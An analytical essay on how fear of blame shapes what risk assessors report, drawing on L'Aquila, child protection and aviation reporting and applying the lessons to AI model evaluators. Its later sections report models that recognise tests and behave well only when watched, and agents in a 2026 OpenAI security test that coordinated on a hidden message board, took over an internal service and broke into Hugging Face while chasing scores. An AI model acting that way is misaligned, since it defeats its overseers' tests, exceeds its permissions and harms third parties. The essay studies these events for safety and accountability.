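In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and the six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The court found that they had negligently downplayed the risk of an earthquake (Mackinnon, 2014, *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*), though many people abroad thought Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict one. The judge, Marco Billi, considered their assessment superficial and thought it had wrongly reassured residents that they would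 be safe at home.

Billi explained his reasons in 943 pages. According to Physics World, he criticised the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of civil protection. Rosen (2014) reported that a wiretap implicated Bertolaso in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public, and in planting the idea that the release of energy made the town safer.

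An appeal court cleared the six experts on 10 November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015 (*Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from the geophysics institute INGV) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015).

The officials seem mainly to have wanted to calm people down, so fear of blame does not explain the false reassurance. The case is better evidence of what can happen when powerful people want a particular answer from experts. An AI company could leave its evaluators' careful report unchanged and still repeat the mistake, if a spokesman then told reporters that the model was safe.

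The courts took three years after the first verdict to distinguish the experts who had assessed the danger from the official who had reassured the public. In the meantime, any Italian scientist could see that reassuring people might lead to prison. Nobody seems to have compared Italian hazard warnings from before and after the convictions, so we don't know whether the warnings became more cautious. If they did, some of the extra warnings may have been justified, as some of the additional care applications in England were.

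### "Ruled out" and "cannot rule out"

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests and the company's conclusions. Since 2025 some of these conclusions have become less definite. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These stronger safeguards are meant partly for models that could help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons of mass destruction. In the same announcement, Anthropic was more definite about the next level, writing that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4.

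OpenAI took a similar approach that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system High in biological and chemical capability, although it acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could give a novice the help that defines a High rating.

Readers can easily take "ruled out" to mean that a danger does not exist, when evaluators can only mean that they looked for it with certain tools, for a certain time, and found too little to worry them. "Cannot rule out" is more modest but much vaguer, because it fits a 1% chance of danger as well as a 60% chance. An executive who reads it learns that evaluators have some doubt, but not whether to act on it.

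Anthropic's 2026 reports use more graded wording, such as the August claim that severe undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". This is more informative than a bare verdict, but one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in ten and another one in a thousand. If the company's threshold were 1%, the first reader would block the model and the second would release it.

### What a passed test shows

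A model that gets a low score on a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill, but it may also have held back, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to draw the skill out. Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model that behaves well in a staged scenario may behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

Some models suspect that they are being tested. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

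An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and the test exposes 80% of dangerous ones. A pass then cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise tests and always behave well in them. The test then exposes only 40% of dangerous models, and a pass cuts the chance only to about 6%.

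More tests of the same kind hardly help, because a model that recognised the first will recognise the rest. After ten passes the chance would still be about 5%. But ten passes look far more convincing than one in a system card, and they give an evaluator much more to point to if someone later asks why she approved the model. She would learn more from a single test that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use. A failed test is still informative, because a model that does something dangerous when it suspects a test has shown that it can.

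### When a plain answer is better

An evaluator can protect herself from blame by hedging as well as by sounding confident. If she writes that she cannot rule out a danger, almost nothing that happens later will prove her wrong, because she gave a warning without predicting harm. In L'Aquila, experts could truthfully have said on any day of the past century that they could not rule out an earthquake, but residents needed to know whether the danger was higher than usual that week and whether they should sleep outdoors.

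An executive has to decide whether to release a model, and a list of uncertainties may leave her guessing what the evaluator would do. A clear recommendation can be honest even when the evidence is poor. A surgeon who thinks an operation has a 70% chance of success can still say plainly that she would operate.

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted extra safeguards in 2025 when they could have waited for firmer evidence, so their hedged wording was not just a way to avoid a decision. But an evaluator who reports every doubt as a danger hides her estimate as much as if she had dismissed the doubts. Tetlock and Mellers describe the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which an analyst justifies an exaggerated warning by pointing out that underestimating an enemy would have been much worse. The greater harm from underestimating may be a good reason to act on a small probability, but it doesn't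 make the probability larger.

An evaluator can avoid both evasions by giving her estimate and her recommendation separately. She might write that a model has about a 5% chance of giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and that she would not release it until stronger safeguards had been tested successfully. An executive could act on her report, and a critic could later check it.

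## When does blame keep doubts out of the record?

An evaluator's doubt has to pass through several people before it reaches the executive who decides. Suppose a model behaves well in a sabotage test, but its written reasoning makes the evaluator suspect that it recognised the test. She has to tell a colleague, and one of them has to write the doubt down. Her manager then condenses forty pages of findings into two, a lawyer may ask to see the draft, and the executive has to notice one sentence in a long file.

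Blame can stop the doubt at any of these points. The evaluator may keep quiet because she approved the previous model, or mention her suspicion in conversation but leave it out of her notes. Her manager may change "I think the model knew" to "some uncertainty remains about test realism". The lawyer may move the point into a confidential memo that few people read. Or the team may put it in an appendix to show that they considered it, without changing anything in response.

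A chain of fairly conscientious people can still lose most of the doubts raised. If four people in a row each pass on 80% of the doubts they receive, only 41% reach the executive.

Some doubts should not reach executives, because many are trivial or mistaken and an executive who received them all could not pick out the serious ones. A missing doubt therefore does not by itself suggest that someone was afraid to pass it on. It would be more worrying if most of the missing doubts were ones that could embarrass somebody.

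### Three ways to treat a warning

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three kinds by how they respond to evidence of a problem, and Munro applies his typology to child protection. People in a pathological organisation suppress warnings, avoid responsibility, and punish failures or cover them up. In a bureaucratic organisation, managers acknowledge a warning but do not deal with it, because responsibility is split into compartments and new ideas create problems. People in a generative organisation use information from people of any rank, and train and reward those who bring bad news.

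In a pathological AI company, an evaluator who suspects that the model recognised its test would write nothing, because she remembers what happened to the last person who raised such a point. In a bureaucratic company, she would fill in a form, but the release would go ahead because another team designs the tests. In a generative company, somebody would ask her to build a test that the model could not recognise, and the company would wait for the result before reaching a verdict.

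An outsider comparing the three companies' files could easily misjudge them. The pathological company would have the cleanest record. The bureaucratic company's file would look worst after a disaster, because it would prove that the company had received the warning.

Munro thinks too many child protection agencies are pathological, with staff at all levels trying to cover up mistakes. This is her expert judgment, not a survey result. A large organisation can also contain all three kinds of team.

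### What social workers leave unsaid

Andrew Whittaker, who co-wrote the second story about Jack, spent forty days observing two English child protection services and interviewed 24 of their staff. One service was a group of inner-city council teams, which he observed soon after the Baby P case. *Professional judgment, practitioner expertise and organisational culture in child protection* (Whittaker, 2014) describes a team manager there asking a social worker what they should do about a child. The social worker answered with more detail about what the school had said. The manager asked again, and the social worker, looking tense, went back to the details. When the manager finally told her what to do, she seemed relieved and strode off to do it.

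Whittaker interprets this as "upward delegation", a term from Isabel Menzies Lyth's study of hospital nurses, in which staff push decisions up the hierarchy to escape responsibility for them. The social worker may have had no opinion, but staff trained abroad noticed the same habit among their British colleagues. One of them pointed out that it didn't protect workers, because every inquiry she had read had blamed the worker anyway. The staff who did it were mostly less experienced. Several of the most experienced had come to feel safer when they stated their own view and argued for it.

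New social workers may learn such habits before they qualify. For *Defensive practice as 'fear-based' practice*, Whittaker and Havard (2015) held three group discussions with ninety final-year students in total. According to the National Elf Service's summary of the study, *Something old something new defensive practice in social work*, most students could describe defensive behaviour from their work placements. Their examples included exaggerating risks, avoiding supervision, hiding a file and being wary of challenging a manager. They saw this behaviour less as a deliberate tactic than as part of a culture that people picked up without questioning. Students see only part of what goes on in an office, and these students were nervous about starting work, so their accounts are better evidence of what newcomers learn than of how common defensive behaviour is.

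People who raise doubts may still be overruled. For *Social worker experience of fatal child abuse*, Pollard (2018) interviewed four social workers who had each dealt with a child who later died, in three cases after an assault. One, whom he calls Anna, had found a baby's substitute carer cold and asked for a different placement. Her managers refused, and the baby died of an assault at three months old while in that woman's care. Another, Claire, had seen suspicious marks on a baby's feet and tried unsuccessfully to get an order to protect her. The social workers knew about the deaths when they were interviewed, so they may have remembered their doubts as firmer than they were. Eight people had offered to take part, but two worried that they might be identified or that it would harm their careers, and Pollard advised them not to go ahead.

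Managers sometimes overrule doubts for lack of time rather than out of fear. A social worker in Whittaker's study visited a couple after a neighbour's complaint, learned that the children were out, and wanted to go back and see them. The duty manager decided to close the case because there was no time. A manager who isn't afraid of blame could refuse an evaluator's request for another week of tests before a launch for the same reason.

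### The measure that was not supposed to blame anyone

Once a month, nurses in English hospitals recorded which patients had any of four common harms: pressure ulcers, injuries from falls, urinary infections in patients with catheters, and blood clots. The census covered about 200,000 patients at a time. Its designers wanted each ward to track its own progress, and they stated that the figures were for learning and not for finding fault. Staff still came to see the census as a way of spreading blame.

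For *Taking the heat or taking the temperature?*, Armstrong, Brewster and colleagues (2018) observed 19 health service organisations for about 115 hours and conducted 126 interviews. Few front-line staff used the patient safety figures to improve their own work. Many assumed that somebody higher up would use them to rank hospitals, although nobody had compiled a league table. They had reason to be suspicious, because the results were public and payments depended on them. One senior member of staff described a target of about 15% fewer pressure ulcers, with a possible £50,000 fine for missing it.

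Staff then left some harms out of the data or recorded them as something else. One community service recorded a fall at a patient's home only if its own staff saw it, which was contrary to the guidance. An expert on blood clots told the researchers that people tried to reclassify pressure ulcers as "moisture lesions", which did not count. A pressure ulcer that developed within 72 hours of a patient's arrival was attributed to whoever had cared for the patient before, so district nurses complained that the timing of a visit, at 71 hours or at 72 and a half, decided whose fault it was.

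Armstrong and colleagues did not measure how many harms went missing, and some of the errors came from honest confusion over vague definitions. Hospitals that used the measure had also improved their care, whatever the reason. But the study is a warning to any AI company that hopes to get candour by announcing a no-blame policy. Staff judged the scheme by the fines, the publicity and their experience of earlier schemes. If a company counts the problems its evaluators report and then uses the count in performance reviews, it should expect evaluators to relabel problems so that they aren't counted, as happened with "moisture lesions".

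### Denmark's reporting law

Denmark offers better evidence, because its aviation regulator first weakened the protection for people who reported problems and later strengthened it. In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the regulator to disclose the contents of the safety reports it had received. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. Accident investigators also stopped sharing supplementary information.

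Before the law changed, fear of sanctions kept Danish air traffic controllers from reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft fly closer together than the rules allow. In 2001, parliament voted unanimously to require pilots, controllers and others to report any irregularity that might have affected safety, short of an accident or incident. In return, prosecutors could not use a report against the person who had filed it, and the authorities could not disclose it. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that breaking this confidentiality became an offence.

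Denmark reported the results to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Over the first two years, the number of reports about flight operations was more than 75% higher than under the old system. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control and were of a type that people had not previously reported, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. Reporting continued at a similar rate, and by March 2007 the total had reached 20,722, an average of about 3,700 a year.

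The law both protected people who reported and made it illegal not to, so the increase alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. The earlier fall is stronger evidence, because the duty to report didn't change in 1997. Pilots and airlines had only learned that outsiders could read their reports. The evidence for the fall is two annual totals from one official's slides, but it fits the common view in aviation. Air traffic professionals elsewhere in Europe blamed the courts and parts of the press for people's reluctance to report, according to *EATM Safety Data Reporting*. PSQH's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* finds a huge increase in reporting in every system that moved to confidentiality, though one of its two examples comes from Peter Nørbjerg, who investigated incidents for Danish air traffic control.

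An AI evaluator has less protection than a Danish controller. She can be named in a newspaper, and a court can order the company to produce her notes. She also reports a different kind of thing. A controller who reports a near miss describes an event that is over, and the flight has landed. An evaluator who reports a doubt may hold up a product, so her managers have a reason to wish she hadn't, even if nobody will ever punish her. Denmark's law would help with the first problem but not with the second. (Some countries and companies have confidential channels for AI staff too, but those mostly serve people who report misconduct.)

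### Why a low count proves little

The number of problems a team reports is the number it finds multiplied by the share it chooses to report. A safety team that finds 20 problems with a model and reports 80% of them has a count of 16, while a team that finds 40 and reports 10% has a count of 4. A manager who looked only at the counts would praise the second team and investigate what had gone wrong in the first.

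In a study of medication errors published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, found higher error counts in hospital units with better leadership. She had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. She concluded that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses in some other units feared the consequences of doing so. A second researcher, who visited the units without knowing their error counts, found large differences in how openly people discussed mistakes, and the more open units generally had higher counts.

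Only eight units took part, and good leaders might have been running units where the work was harder. The finding also doesn't mean that a high count is good news, because an organisation that welcomes reports can easily attribute any increase in errors to better reporting. American air traffic controllers' reported errors rose by more than 50% between the 2009 and 2010 financial years. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the service, attributed this mostly to new voluntary and automated reporting, but government auditors only partly agreed in *FAA’s Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013).

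A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Danish regulators noticed from the new reports that private pilots often strayed onto runways they should have stayed off, and began a campaign to prevent this in autumn 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Christensen presented this as gradual improvement, and it probably was, since the campaign targeted a single airport with a complicated layout. The jump in 2003 could mean the campaign had taught pilots to recognise and report the mistake. But pilots could also have grown tired of reporting it by 2006.

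Calculating the true number of problems requires an estimate of how many go unreported. Paul Wilson, an official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told FlightGlobal he believed that controllers probably failed to report more than ten incidents for each one they reported. An AI company could get a better estimate by planting known faults, such as a corrupted test result, and counting how many its evaluators reported. If they reported seven out of ten, the company could estimate that roughly 70% of problems get reported. That estimate would probably be too high, because people find it easier to report somebody else's mistake than their own.

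### Doubts as evidence in court

Technology companies have a further reason not to put doubts in writing. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails, chat messages and drafts, through a process called discovery. People who sue over a harmful product often have to show that the company knew of the danger or should have known. An evaluator's message that "this could go badly wrong", written months before an incident, is the kind of evidence they look for, and a jury may read it with hindsight.

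Company lawyers therefore advise staff to write carefully. Some of this advice is sensible, since an engineer who calls a minor fault "catastrophic" in a chat message misleads her colleagues as well as a future jury. Lawyers can also take charge of sensitive research, because attorney-client privilege in American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The privilege covers the communications but not the facts in them, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* in 1981, so an opponent's lawyer can still question the evaluator under oath about what she saw the model do.

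Privilege has a drawback for safety, because a company can lose it by sharing the document too widely. The doubt goes to a lawyer, whose job is to protect the company from lawsuits, and it may never reach the engineers who could fix the model or the outside organisation checking it. The lawyer can prevent this by passing the warning on quickly, and some surely do.

Keeping a doubt out of the record does not always protect a company in court. A written doubt is most dangerous to a company that does not intend to act on it. If the company investigates the doubt and changes the model, the record is good evidence that it took care. A company that never looked for problems may still have to pay damages if a court decides that it should have known about them, and a company that destroys documents when it expects a lawsuit can be punished for that alone.

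### The claims about Meta

In September 2025 current and former Meta employees accused the company's lawyers of shaping and suppressing research on children's safety on its virtual reality products. They had given documents to the US Congress, and *The Washington Post* reported their claims. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified to a Senate subcommittee.

They dated the change to 2021, when another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research about the harm Instagram might do to teenagers. They claimed that lawyers then screened sensitive studies and sometimes edited or blocked them. Researchers also learned that they could reduce legal risk by working under attorney-client privilege or by describing their findings in vaguer terms. In the most serious example, a teenager in Germany told Meta's researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his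 younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that a manager ordered the recording and written notes of this deleted.

Meta rejected the account as a false story pieced together from a few examples. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety and well-being. It also pointed out that privacy rules require a company to delete information from children under 13 if a parent hasn't consented.

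The employees made these claims, some of them before Congress, and supplied documents to support them. But no one has established that the lawyers meant to hide dangers from the people who could have reduced them, or that any child was harmed as a result. Meta's figure of 180 studies doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show what researchers felt free to ask or how they wrote up the answers. The deletion in Germany might have been a cover-up or compliance with privacy law, or a manager might have been glad that the law required it.

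That October, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in a separate lawsuit about teenagers' mental health that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers on their findings. She applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had destroyed findings. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was liable.

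If the employees are right, Meta reacted to Haugen's leak much as Danish pilots reacted to the freedom of information ruling. In both cases, people learned that outsiders could read what they had written, and then wrote less or wrote it differently. But the Danish pilots were protecting themselves, whereas Meta's researchers say they wanted to write the findings down and the company stopped them. A promise not to punish individual evaluators would not prevent a company from doing that.

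### Writing more out of fear

Fear of exposure can also lead people to write more. One social worker in Whittaker's study was working with a family squatting in a garage. When the local press took an interest, senior managers opened the file and asked why her latest work was not in it. She had spent the whole previous day with the family. After that she kept her notes up to date, and told Whittaker, "The fear drives you to that." Those notes would help the next social worker to take on a child's case.

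Fear distorts what people choose to write about. A clinician at the study's second service, which assessed families for the courts, complained that councils' files were full of what the social worker had done, such as how many times she had telephoned. He wanted to know about the child, and had to search the "background noise" for a few useful facts.

Wilkins (2017), in *How is supervision recorded in child and family social work?*, analysed 244 records that managers in one London council had written after discussing cases with their social workers. Most described recent events and then listed tasks, usually without giving reasons for them. He examined fifty of them more closely and found that only a quarter contained any analysis and that managers hardly ever noted a second possible explanation of the facts. Wilkins concluded that managers wrote the records mainly to show that they were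 supervising. They may well have discussed doubts that they did not write down, but a colleague who took over the case would not have known about them.

Readers can't easily tell from a document alone whether its author was protecting herself. Whittaker and Havard gave their ninety students the case of a social worker who recorded a disagreement with her manager about whether somebody was at risk. A third of the students called this severely defensive, and 29% thought it was not defensive at all. Both groups could be right, since a note like this protects its author and also lets the next reader learn that two professionals disagreed.

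For a safety team, an evaluator's motive for recording a doubt matters less than whether the executive can act on it. An evaluator who writes that the model probably recognised three of the five tests, and that she would not rely on them, may be protecting herself from blame, but the executive can now decide whether to rely on those tests.

The court service in Whittaker's study suggests one way to get more notes like that. Its staff debated rival explanations of a family in group meetings, and outsiders normally examined only the finished report, which then had to withstand questioning in court. In the council teams, managers could open a social worker's notes at any time. Whittaker thought that being free to be wrong in private helped the court staff think, though they also had more time and were not directly responsible for keeping the child safe.

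An AI company could let its evaluators argue in the same way before they commit to a report. But a court could still demand the drafts, and if the company routinely threw them away, an investigator might never learn that anyone had disagreed. The company could instead require the final report to include every serious unresolved objection, with a reply from the person who decided to go ahead. Anthropic's policy of sending internal criticism to its board with the Risk Report partly does this. An evaluator might record her objection only to protect herself, but someone with the power to stop the release would have to answer it.

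## What have AI incidents shown so far?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI later published an account of what its staff had noticed in the weeks before the incident and what they had done about it. AI companies rarely reveal so much about their decisions, so this incident shows unusually clearly how people who work on AI safety come to be blamed.

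### The decision to let the test run

The test measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it had switched off some of the usual protections to measure the models' full abilities. Running the test was therefore itself a go/no-go decision, made for the sake of safety. A dangerous model might do harm during the test, but without the test the company would know less about the danger.

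The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and many copies of one model can work as agents at once.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission | Work with the models continued |
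| 27 June | An alert led responders to a security test whose agents were using the message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | Staff restarted the security tests |
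| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to their own models | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so the restart on 7 July was probably the most important of these decisions. OpenAI's responders had treated the trouble as a security problem and took sensible steps for one, closing the gaps they knew of and warning the maker of the affected software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that by late August the company saw misalignment as a main cause. The models had pursued a good score by means nobody had allowed and rarely gave up, even when a task was impossible.

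Restarting the tests after the responders had repaired the software was reasonable if the software was at fault, but if the fault lay in the models, the models would look for another gap when the tests resumed.

The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although one team had seen it in May and responders had come across it on 27 June. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear. Each group may have dealt only with its own part of the problem, as people do in Westrum's bureaucratic organisations.

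### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI published its article and its technical report on 26 August. In the article, it conceded that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". Only the first wording is an admission of fault, since "could have" means just that staff might have acted differently. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but a lawyer suing the company would quote "should have". The article also mentions the sighting in May but not the advice of 27 June.

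Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own findings the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, but they reported that it had removed nothing important beyond what they marked. They were grateful for the access and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

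Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were less impressed with the investigation. Their main objection was that OpenAI had chosen its own investigators and decided what they could see. The three investigators never had access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They received much of the data only near the end, when it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened. They also had too much material to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse it, and that model had taken part in the incident.

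The study's scope is an even greater limitation for anyone trying to assign blame. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or the earlier incidents in training, including the sighting in May. Almost everything the public knows about the human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how those decisions look.

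### Who blamed whom

The first headlines blamed the models. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites one broadcaster's report that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told the outlet that OpenAI's disclosure was a public relations exercise first and an apology second. He also pointed out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. A company therefore has both legal and reputational reasons to say the models acted on their own.

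ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs the hacked company, Hugging Face, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, blamed OpenAI and its leaders, and in September he opened an investigation through a subcommittee he chairs. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he used the same word for the decisions of OpenAI's leadership. Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and asked for a wide range of internal documents, which may show who was on call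 on 27 June.

Senator Hawley supported his demand by citing three researchers at Anthropic, who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Many people urge evaluators to give frank numerical estimates like this one, and within days Hawley was using it in an investigation of a different company. The researchers may have wanted that, but a more cautious evaluator might decide to keep her own estimate private.

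In a letter sent the day before Hawley's investigation became public, Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of limiting the outside investigation. He asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts that agents had left on public websites, a wording that presumes a failure. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. The questions about the committee are more useful for preventing the next incident, because the answers would show whether advice reached the people who could act on it.

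The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and that one newspaper said it had been under way for months. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes it as an inquiry into the whole industry, so it is not only about the Hugging Face incident and may have begun before it. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida have also taken action, and other attorneys general have written jointly about AI regulation.

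In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry about much of the language around these inquiries. They argue that words like "rogue" make the incident sound like a strange new event that nobody could have controlled, when people at OpenAI had set the models' goals and loosened the rules. They think an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved is helping to build the company's defence. They would start with managers' decisions and treat the incident as an ordinary failure of safeguards.

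OpenAI's own findings give them some support. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and controls that its customers' models have, attempts to break into infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. An evaluator could reply that she had to remove those protections to find out what the models could do. But OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and nobody used it in this test. Monitoring need not have weakened the models, so its absence is harder to excuse.

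Studying the models is still worthwhile. OpenAI learned, for example, that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. This suggests an easy precaution, giving models a safe way to give up. An inquiry into management alone might have missed this pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues want to move blame from the models to management, but it may not stay with management. An inquiry that works backwards through the decisions will reach the member of staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue. Inquiries into child deaths have often begun by examining an agency and ended by blaming a social worker. So far, outsiders have mostly criticised OpenAI as a company or its leadership. Both senators addressed their letters to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and no evaluator seems to have become publicly associated with the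 failure.

### Did OpenAI miss the signals?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" and cites OpenAI's technical report as the source, though OpenAI had described the same events more neutrally. Nguyen and colleagues go further in their timeline, which describes the May sighting as "warning signs ignored" and the 27 June alert as "overridden".

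Their entry for 27 June also contains an error that makes the decision look worse. They write that about 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues' figures are for 8 to 13 July, on a second message board that agents set up after OpenAI's repairs had wiped out the first, so the staff on call in June could not have seen any of those messages or files. It is an easy mistake, and it shows how knowing the outcome can distort an account of an earlier decision, as it did in Fischhoff's experiments.

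It is fairer to judge each decision separately, by what people knew at the time. In late May, a team saw one agent doing something it should not. Models often cheat on tests in small ways, and the sighting may have looked like one more example. Blumenthal cites a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". If so, staff had seen many such signs come to nothing, which helps explain why they did not act on this one. It also means the company had more evidence of a pattern than any one sighting provided.

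By 27 June the evidence was stronger, since responders had connected a security alert to a particular test and found its agents communicating. Whether they should have stopped the test depends on how often such alerts are harmless and how much harm stopping would do. Suppose that only one such alert in a hundred comes before a serious breach. Someone who always lets the test run will be right 99 times out of 100, and press coverage of the one breach will make her decision look negligent. But if a breach is more than 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, she should stop the test every time and accept that she will usually be wrong. Interrupting an internal test for a day or two doesn't affect customers, so even a very small chance of a breach was probably enough reason to stop. The advice of 27 June therefore looks doubtful even without considering the outcome, unless such alerts were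 far more common than one would guess.

The case against the restart on 7 July is even stronger. By then, responders knew that models under test had taken control of an internal service. They had closed every gap they knew of, and the agents later got out through one that nobody knew about. The responders can fairly say they could not have foreseen that route, but they only needed to ask whether models that had broken out once might try again, and wait for an answer. The people who had seen the message board could have helped answer that question, but the leaders in charge had not heard from them.

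So the criticism that signals were missed is weak for May, reasonable for June and fairly strong for July. All three judgments depend on OpenAI's description of what each group knew, and the people making them already know the outcome. A better check would be to mix the June alert with a few dozen others and show them to experienced responders who had never heard of the incident.

OpenAI's reassurances have a similar weakness. The company calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so they would naturally do well on this case and may do worse on the next one.

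### The people who lost their jobs

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. There is no sign that any of them had advised letting the test run.

The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Wang she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company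 had given her that access for recruitment work and had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI said that all three employees had more than once broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators, but it did not publish details. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The same leader strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. In a later interview, Korbak and Balesni told Roose and Newton (*Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, 2026) that they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

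An outsider cannot settle this dispute. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the dismissals in public. But colleagues who do not know the details will draw their own conclusions. The three wrote in their joint letter that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had left current employees "afraid to speak". They are hardly neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of their former colleagues. Still, the English nurses distrusted their no-blame safety census because of what they believed managers would do with the figures, and OpenAI's staff may likewise react to what they believe about the company, even if its explanation is true.

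An evaluator who fears a public scandal after approving a dangerous model has a reason to share her doubts with METR, because an outside opinion spreads the responsibility. Fear of her employer, if it is real, would instead discourage her from sharing those doubts outside the company. She could easily have both fears.

Other people left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and NPR reports that the Hugging Face incident contributed to the decision. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

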